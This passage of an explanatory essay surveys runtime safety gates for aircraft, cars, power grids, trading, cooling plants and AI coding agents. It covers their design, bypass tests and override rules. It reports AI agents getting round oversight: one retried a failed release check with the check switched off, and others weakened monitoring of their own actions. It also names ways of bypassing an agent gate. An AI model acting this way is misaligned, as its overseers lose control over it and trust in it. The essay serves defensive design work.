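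A monitor can't enforce every safety property. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a service meets all three requirements, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A gate can't prevent a lightning strike on a power line, but it can reject commands that would leave the grid unable to survive one, which is the purpose of the N-1 rule.

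Schneider's monitor can always respond by stopping the program. Stopping an aircraft's controls in flight would not prevent a crash, so a gate there needs a fallback that keeps controlling the aircraft. Giving a monitor more powers can also let it enforce more rules. Later researchers showed this for monitors that can hold back an action and insert it later, according to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies this theory to AI agents.

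Monitors that can only stop a program are easier to combine than monitors that trigger a fallback action. If one enforces a price limit and another a position limit, running both enforces both limits. Fallbacks can conflict, for example if one makes an aircraft climb to avoid the ground while another makes it descend to avoid a second aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe the design of systems with several recovery manoeuvres as an area of active research.

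### Actions that resist calculation

For some actions, better software or faster computers would not be enough to meet the seven conditions.

*Delayed effects* make the horizon too long. Suppose a coding agent misconfigures a company's data backups, and nobody notices until someone needs to restore a file 30 days later. If the agent makes 50 changes a day, the gate will have approved 1,500 more changes before anyone discovers the mistake. Sometimes a designer can shorten the delay, here by requiring a trial restoration after each backup change. There is no similar test for whether a new hiring policy will drive away good staff over the next five years.

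*Social effects* depend on how people respond. A bank might ask an AI system to write to customers about a rumour that the bank is short of money. The letter could calm them, or it could alert many of them to the rumour and cause a rush of withdrawals. A gate for a driverless car can assume that another car won't brake harder than its tyres allow, but there is no comparable physical limit on how customers respond to a letter, which depends partly on what they expect other customers to do.

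*Open-ended actions* permit later actions that nobody has specified. An agent might ask to hire a contractor, or to start a second agent and give it a password. The gate can check the request, but the effects of granting it depend on what the contractor or second agent does next. If those later actions don't pass through a gate, the system loses complete mediation. Even if they do, each may be acceptable while the task as a whole goes wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that no current system reliably bridges, at scale, the gap between the safety of single actions and that of whole tasks.

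*Released information* can't be taken back. A company can cancel a faulty order or restore a deleted file, but it can't make people forget a trade secret or be sure that they have destroyed every copy. The gate can check who will receive a message and whether it contains a known password, but it can't calculate what the recipients will combine the information with or whom they will pass it to. Holding each message for ten minutes before sending it would let a person cancel it, but only if someone noticed the mistake in that time.

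## What the gates have in common and where they differ

Engineers have built or tested gates for six kinds of system. In most of them, the gate can calculate at least part of an action's effect beforehand. The table uses Auto GCAS for aircraft and combines several designs for some of the other systems.

| System | Proposed action | Time to decide | How the gate predicts the effect | Limit and who sets it | Fallback | Best measured result |
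|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A pilot's flight commands | Seconds | Simulates its own recovery over a terrain map | Clearance from the ground; designers | Roll level and climb | 12 F-16s saved, by the Air Force's count |
| Cars | A planned path | Under a second | Calculates stopping distances or likely collisions | Safe distances and traffic rules; developers, standards bodies and lawmakers | Brake, or take the most similar path that passes | Simulated collisions down from 91.5 to 4.6 per thousand miles |
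| Power grids | A switching or output command | Seconds to minutes | Simulates the grid after the command | Line ratings and voltage range; operators and standards bodies | Keep the present setting and ask an operator | Unsafe approvals in a simulated attack down from 95% to 3.1% |
| Stock markets | An order | A millisecond, at 1,000 orders a second | Adds the order to running totals | Price, size and position; brokers, under regulators' rules | Don't send the order | $248 billion of Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion basket stopped |
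| Data-centre and building cooling | Temperature and equipment settings | Minutes | Compares the forecasts of ten neural networks | Temperature and equipment ranges; plant operators | Return to the conventional controller | 9–13% less energy, with limits kept about as often as before |
| Software agents | A shell command or similar action | No fixed deadline | An AI model reads the command and the user's requests | Written rules and the user's permission; developer and user | Find a safer route or ask the user | 89% of dangerous commands blocked, against 13.6% by human testers |

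These results measure different things, so they can't show which gate is best. The aircraft figure leaves out the crashes that Auto GCAS failed to stop, and the cooling figure reflects the controller more than its gate. Only Xia's grid figure and Anthropic's software figure are shares of harmful proposals, and in both cases the researchers chose the proposals.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It argues that all four fields face the same problem under different names, and proposes a shared framework similar to aviation's graded certification. The table only partly supports this. The same few precautions protect a gate in any field, but engineers must work out the prediction, the limit and the fallback separately for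 each field.

### Precautions that apply to every gate

Complete mediation means that no action can bypass the gate. The idea goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force that described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or other programs. Wu and colleagues explain in their paper on single-use permissions that a reference monitor must check every relevant access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse.

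*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a way to stop software agents from bypassing the gate. The program that carries out actions accepts only a signed permission from the gate, and the permission must match the exact action. Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, tried three ways around the gate 10,000 times each: calling a tool directly, reaching it through different software, and reusing an old permission for a new action. None of the attempts succeeded.

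However, the paper also reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation. By its definition, the other 0.07% of attempts ended in an action without a valid permission. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. But if those actions really ran, they got past the gate.

The proposer must also be unable to alter the gate, or it could loosen the limits and then propose anything. The SEC requires brokers to keep control of their checks for this reason. Coding agents are a harder case because they often work on the same computer that holds their settings. Anthropic's classifier has rules against an agent changing its own permissions or skipping safeguards. After a software release failed a preliminary check, an agent at Anthropic once tried again with an option that turned the check off. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had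 weakened the monitoring of their own actions. A rule in the classifier helps only if the classifier recognises the attempt, so it is safer to run the gate under an account the agent can't use.

A gate that lacks the information to judge an action should normally reject it. In all 200 tests in which Fatmi's check timed out or an emergency stop was on, the system denied or postponed the action. By contrast, when Citigroup's software had no price for the trader's basket, it gave a warning that the trader could dismiss.

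When information is missing, it is sometimes safer for a gate not to intervene. If Auto GCAS lost its position or its terrain map, it couldn't compute whether a climb would help, so leaving the pilot in control would be safer than taking over.

Finally, a record of decisions lets investigators find out why a gate approved an action. Al-Refai and colleagues call for logs that reveal tampering and for records of which version of the rules applied. Each entry in Fatmi's log identifies the action, the decision, the version of the rules and the state of the system. An operator can use these entries to test a new limit on last month's actions before adopting it. Each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, as do the entries in the log of Rafy's grid gate. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest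 fingerprint elsewhere.

### The gap between approval and execution

The line A example showed how an approval can go out of date. Opening the line in the morning would have left line B with 10 MW to spare, but line B's load then rose by about 0.14 MW a minute. At that rate the spare capacity would have run out after 72 minutes, so an approval would have been safe if it expired after half an hour, but not if it lasted two hours.

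In general, if the gate finds a margin *m* and the load can rise by at most *r* a minute, the approval should last no longer than *m*/*r* minutes. This limit works for gradual changes, but the load can jump at once if another line fails, so the gate also needs to check again just before the breaker opens.

Wu and colleagues, who work at a Chinese security company, published a set of requirements called EBL-Core in September 2026 to close this gap. It has five steps:

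1. The system turns the request into one complete action, with every detail filled in.
2. The gate checks the action and its supporting evidence against two sets of rules. The *root policy* contains limits that nobody can relax in daily use, and the *operational policy* can only add restrictions.
3. If the action passes, the gate records its decision with fingerprints of the action, the evidence and the present conditions, along with the versions of the rules and an expiry time.
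4. A separate step issues a permission that works once.
5. When something tries to use the permission, the system checks everything again. It then carries out the action and marks the permission as used, in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

Each piece of required evidence gets one of five labels: valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. The gate can approve the action only if every piece is valid.

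In the paper's example, a company's finance department asks to send Alice up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The AI system proposes to send 7,500, which is within the root policy's limit of 10,000 and the operational policy's limit of 9,000. The evidence shows that Alice is an approved recipient, that the account holds enough money, and that the required people have agreed. If someone changes the recipient to Bob after the approval, the action's fingerprint no longer matches and the permission is no longer valid.

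The last step can't be interrupted. Otherwise, two payments checked against the same balance could both pass and overdraw the account, and two agents could overload a line by using the same spare capacity.

Wu and colleagues tested a small program that follows these requirements for simulated transfers. It gave the expected result in all 34 tests of the decision rules and all 15 tests of how permissions expire, change or get used. In another 100 trials, one process tried to cancel a permission while another tried to use it, and no payment went through after a cancellation.

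Testing also showed that the program that made the decisions and the one that verified them handled an empty target field differently. One treated it as a formatting error, the other as a mismatch with the original request. The team corrected this, but the two programs still share some code, and the same team wrote both programs and the expected answers. The results show that a program can follow the requirements but not, according to the team, that it is ready for real payments.

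EBL-Core also can't establish that

- the structured request matches what the person wanted,
- the evidence is true,
- every route to the money passes through the gate, or
- the payment system carries out exactly what the gate approved.

A payment to the wrong Alice could therefore pass every check, and so could a grid command based on a false line rating.

The requirements are easier to meet for a bank balance than for a power grid. EBL-Core rejects a permission if the recorded conditions have changed at all. If those conditions included line B's exact load of 60 MW, a rise to 61 MW would invalidate the permission. The designer could instead record that line B carries no more than 70 MW, since opening line A adds 50 MW to line B, which can carry 120 MW. But software can't keep the load constant while a breaker opens, so the gate would also need a margin for changes during that time. EBL-Core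 leaves rules for physical equipment to future work.

### When rejection is also a risk

Declining a stock order, pausing a coding agent or returning a cooling plant to its conventional controller usually does little harm. Rejecting an action can do far more harm on a power grid already heading for an overload, and an aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying.

The cost of a wrong rejection affects how much risk a gate should accept. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the damage if a harmful action goes through, and *R* the damage from blocking a harmless one. If blocking a harmful action costs nothing, the gate should reject when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as

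*p* > *R*/(*R* + *H*).

If a bad order could lose $10 million and a missed trade would cost $1,000, the gate should reject any order with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If blocking a necessary grid command would do as much damage as releasing a bad one, the threshold is 50%. A 1% risk is therefore far too high for the order but acceptable for the grid command.

Few gates can calculate *p*, but designers can still sort actions by what happens if the gate rejects them. If rejecting an action would do little harm, the gate can reject it whenever the action's safety is uncertain. Otherwise, the gate should search for a safer action that solves the same problem, or send the decision to a person who can act in time. An operator may have less than a minute in a grid emergency, and in a car or aircraft there is no time to consult an outside expert.

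The Air Force is working on the problem of conflicting fallbacks. Air Combat Command, which runs the service's fighter squadrons, describes a second system that automatically avoids mid-air collisions and an effort to combine it with Auto GCAS. A combined system could choose one manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the other aircraft.

### Who may override a gate

Some overrides take control away from the AI, and others release an action that the gate would have stopped. The X-62A's safety pilots and Google's cooling operators have the first kind. If they use it unnecessarily, they usually lose only some test time or energy savings. An override that releases an action is more dangerous because it may let through an action that should have been stopped.

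| Gate | Who can release a blocked action | What the override covers |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The pilot | The automatic recovery |
| Hard blocks under EU trading rules | A designated person, after risk staff verify the exception | One trade |
| Citigroup's soft blocks in 2022 | The trader alone | Every soft block on the basket |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user | The whole gate, until the user switches it back on |

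The pilot's override does little to weaken Auto GCAS, because a pilot who has passed out can't use it. The override could still cause harm if the pilot is awake but has lost track of which way is up. The Air Force accepts this risk partly because the gate might be wrong, and a pilot who can see the ground may be the only person able to correct it.

In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, even if the user asks. The user must leave auto mode, which takes a keyboard shortcut, or run the command by hand. This makes the override deliberate, but the classifier doesn't check any commands while auto mode is off. A one-time exception for the blocked command would let the classifier keep checking the others.

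Users switch checks off when they find them annoying. In June 2026, before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks off. A company can set the default for all its staff.

### Do gates reduce performance?

One objection is that a gate makes a system safer only by making it less useful. Several results in earlier sections fit this. The gate on a learned driving network made the simulated car slow down more often, and Xia's best grid gate rejected 22% of safe requests near the voltage limit.

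*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this cost isn't inevitable. In the paper, an agent learns by trial and error while a gate checks each of its actions. The ideal gate replaces every action that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, and no others. With this gate, the best behaviour the agent can learn earns as much reward as the best behaviour that never causes a failure.

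The proof shows that the agent's best performance with the gate equals that of the best safe behaviour. The gate leaves every safe way of behaving unchanged, so the agent can do at least this well. It can't do better, because everything that comes out of the gate is safe.

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, worth 10, 8 and 5 points, and the 10-point route will eventually lead to a crash. An ideal gate blocks only that route, so the robot learns to take the one worth 8. A more cautious gate might also block the 8-point route, leaving only the 5-point route. The robot would then lose 3 points because of a false rejection, which the theorem assumes the gate never makes.

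It also assumes that the agent starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the rewards change over time. It covers the performance an agent eventually reaches, not how long learning takes. None of the gates in the table is known to be ideal in this sense. Oh and colleagues note that the standard way to calculate the largest safe set doesn't work for systems with more than six continuous variables. Their test environment had more than 40, so they trained neural networks to approximate the set.

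One study tested two gates on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. One gate simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. With this gate, the car had no collisions or other violations during training in five runs of each task. The other gate relied on a neural network's score and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two learning methods that had no gate.

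After training, agents with either gate earned at least as much reward as those without one. On the circling task, the gate that used simulation did clearly better than the other methods, perhaps because the agent spent less time on actions that ended in a crash. That gate had no violations, but only because a stationary car is safe, so the result may not carry over to an aircraft or a grid.

A gate can also improve performance when it replaces a slower check. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but they chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway.

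### Do gates make people careless about the proposer?

Another objection is that developers will put less effort into making an AI system safe if they expect a gate to catch its mistakes. In the first section's example, the system proposed 100 harmful actions per million proposals, and a gate that missed 5% of them let five through. If the developers then accepted a system that proposed 2,000 harmful actions per million, the same gate would let 100 through, as many as the original system would have carried out without a gate.

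Training can have the same effect without anyone becoming careless. In Oh and colleagues' method, an agent that proposes an unsafe action gets the reward for the safe action the gate carries out instead. If the replacement is good, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that controllers unaware of a gate may keep triggering it. An agent trained this way should therefore never run without its gate, and a gap in the gate would be more dangerous than it would be for an agent that had learned to avoid unsafe actions.

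Developers could penalise the agent for each rejection. This would encourage safer actions, but it would equally encourage harmful actions that the gate misses. Developers would need a separate test, with a different way of judging harm, to find out which the agent had learned.

The evidence that gates make people careless is mostly indirect, and some users, such as the cloud engineer at Gusto, take more care with risky work.

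Counting rejections can reveal a worsening proposer before it causes damage. ASTM's standard suggests counting them within a single flight, and a developer could also count them for each new version of a model. If the new version makes twice as many harmful proposals and the gate still stops 95% of them, twice as many will get through.
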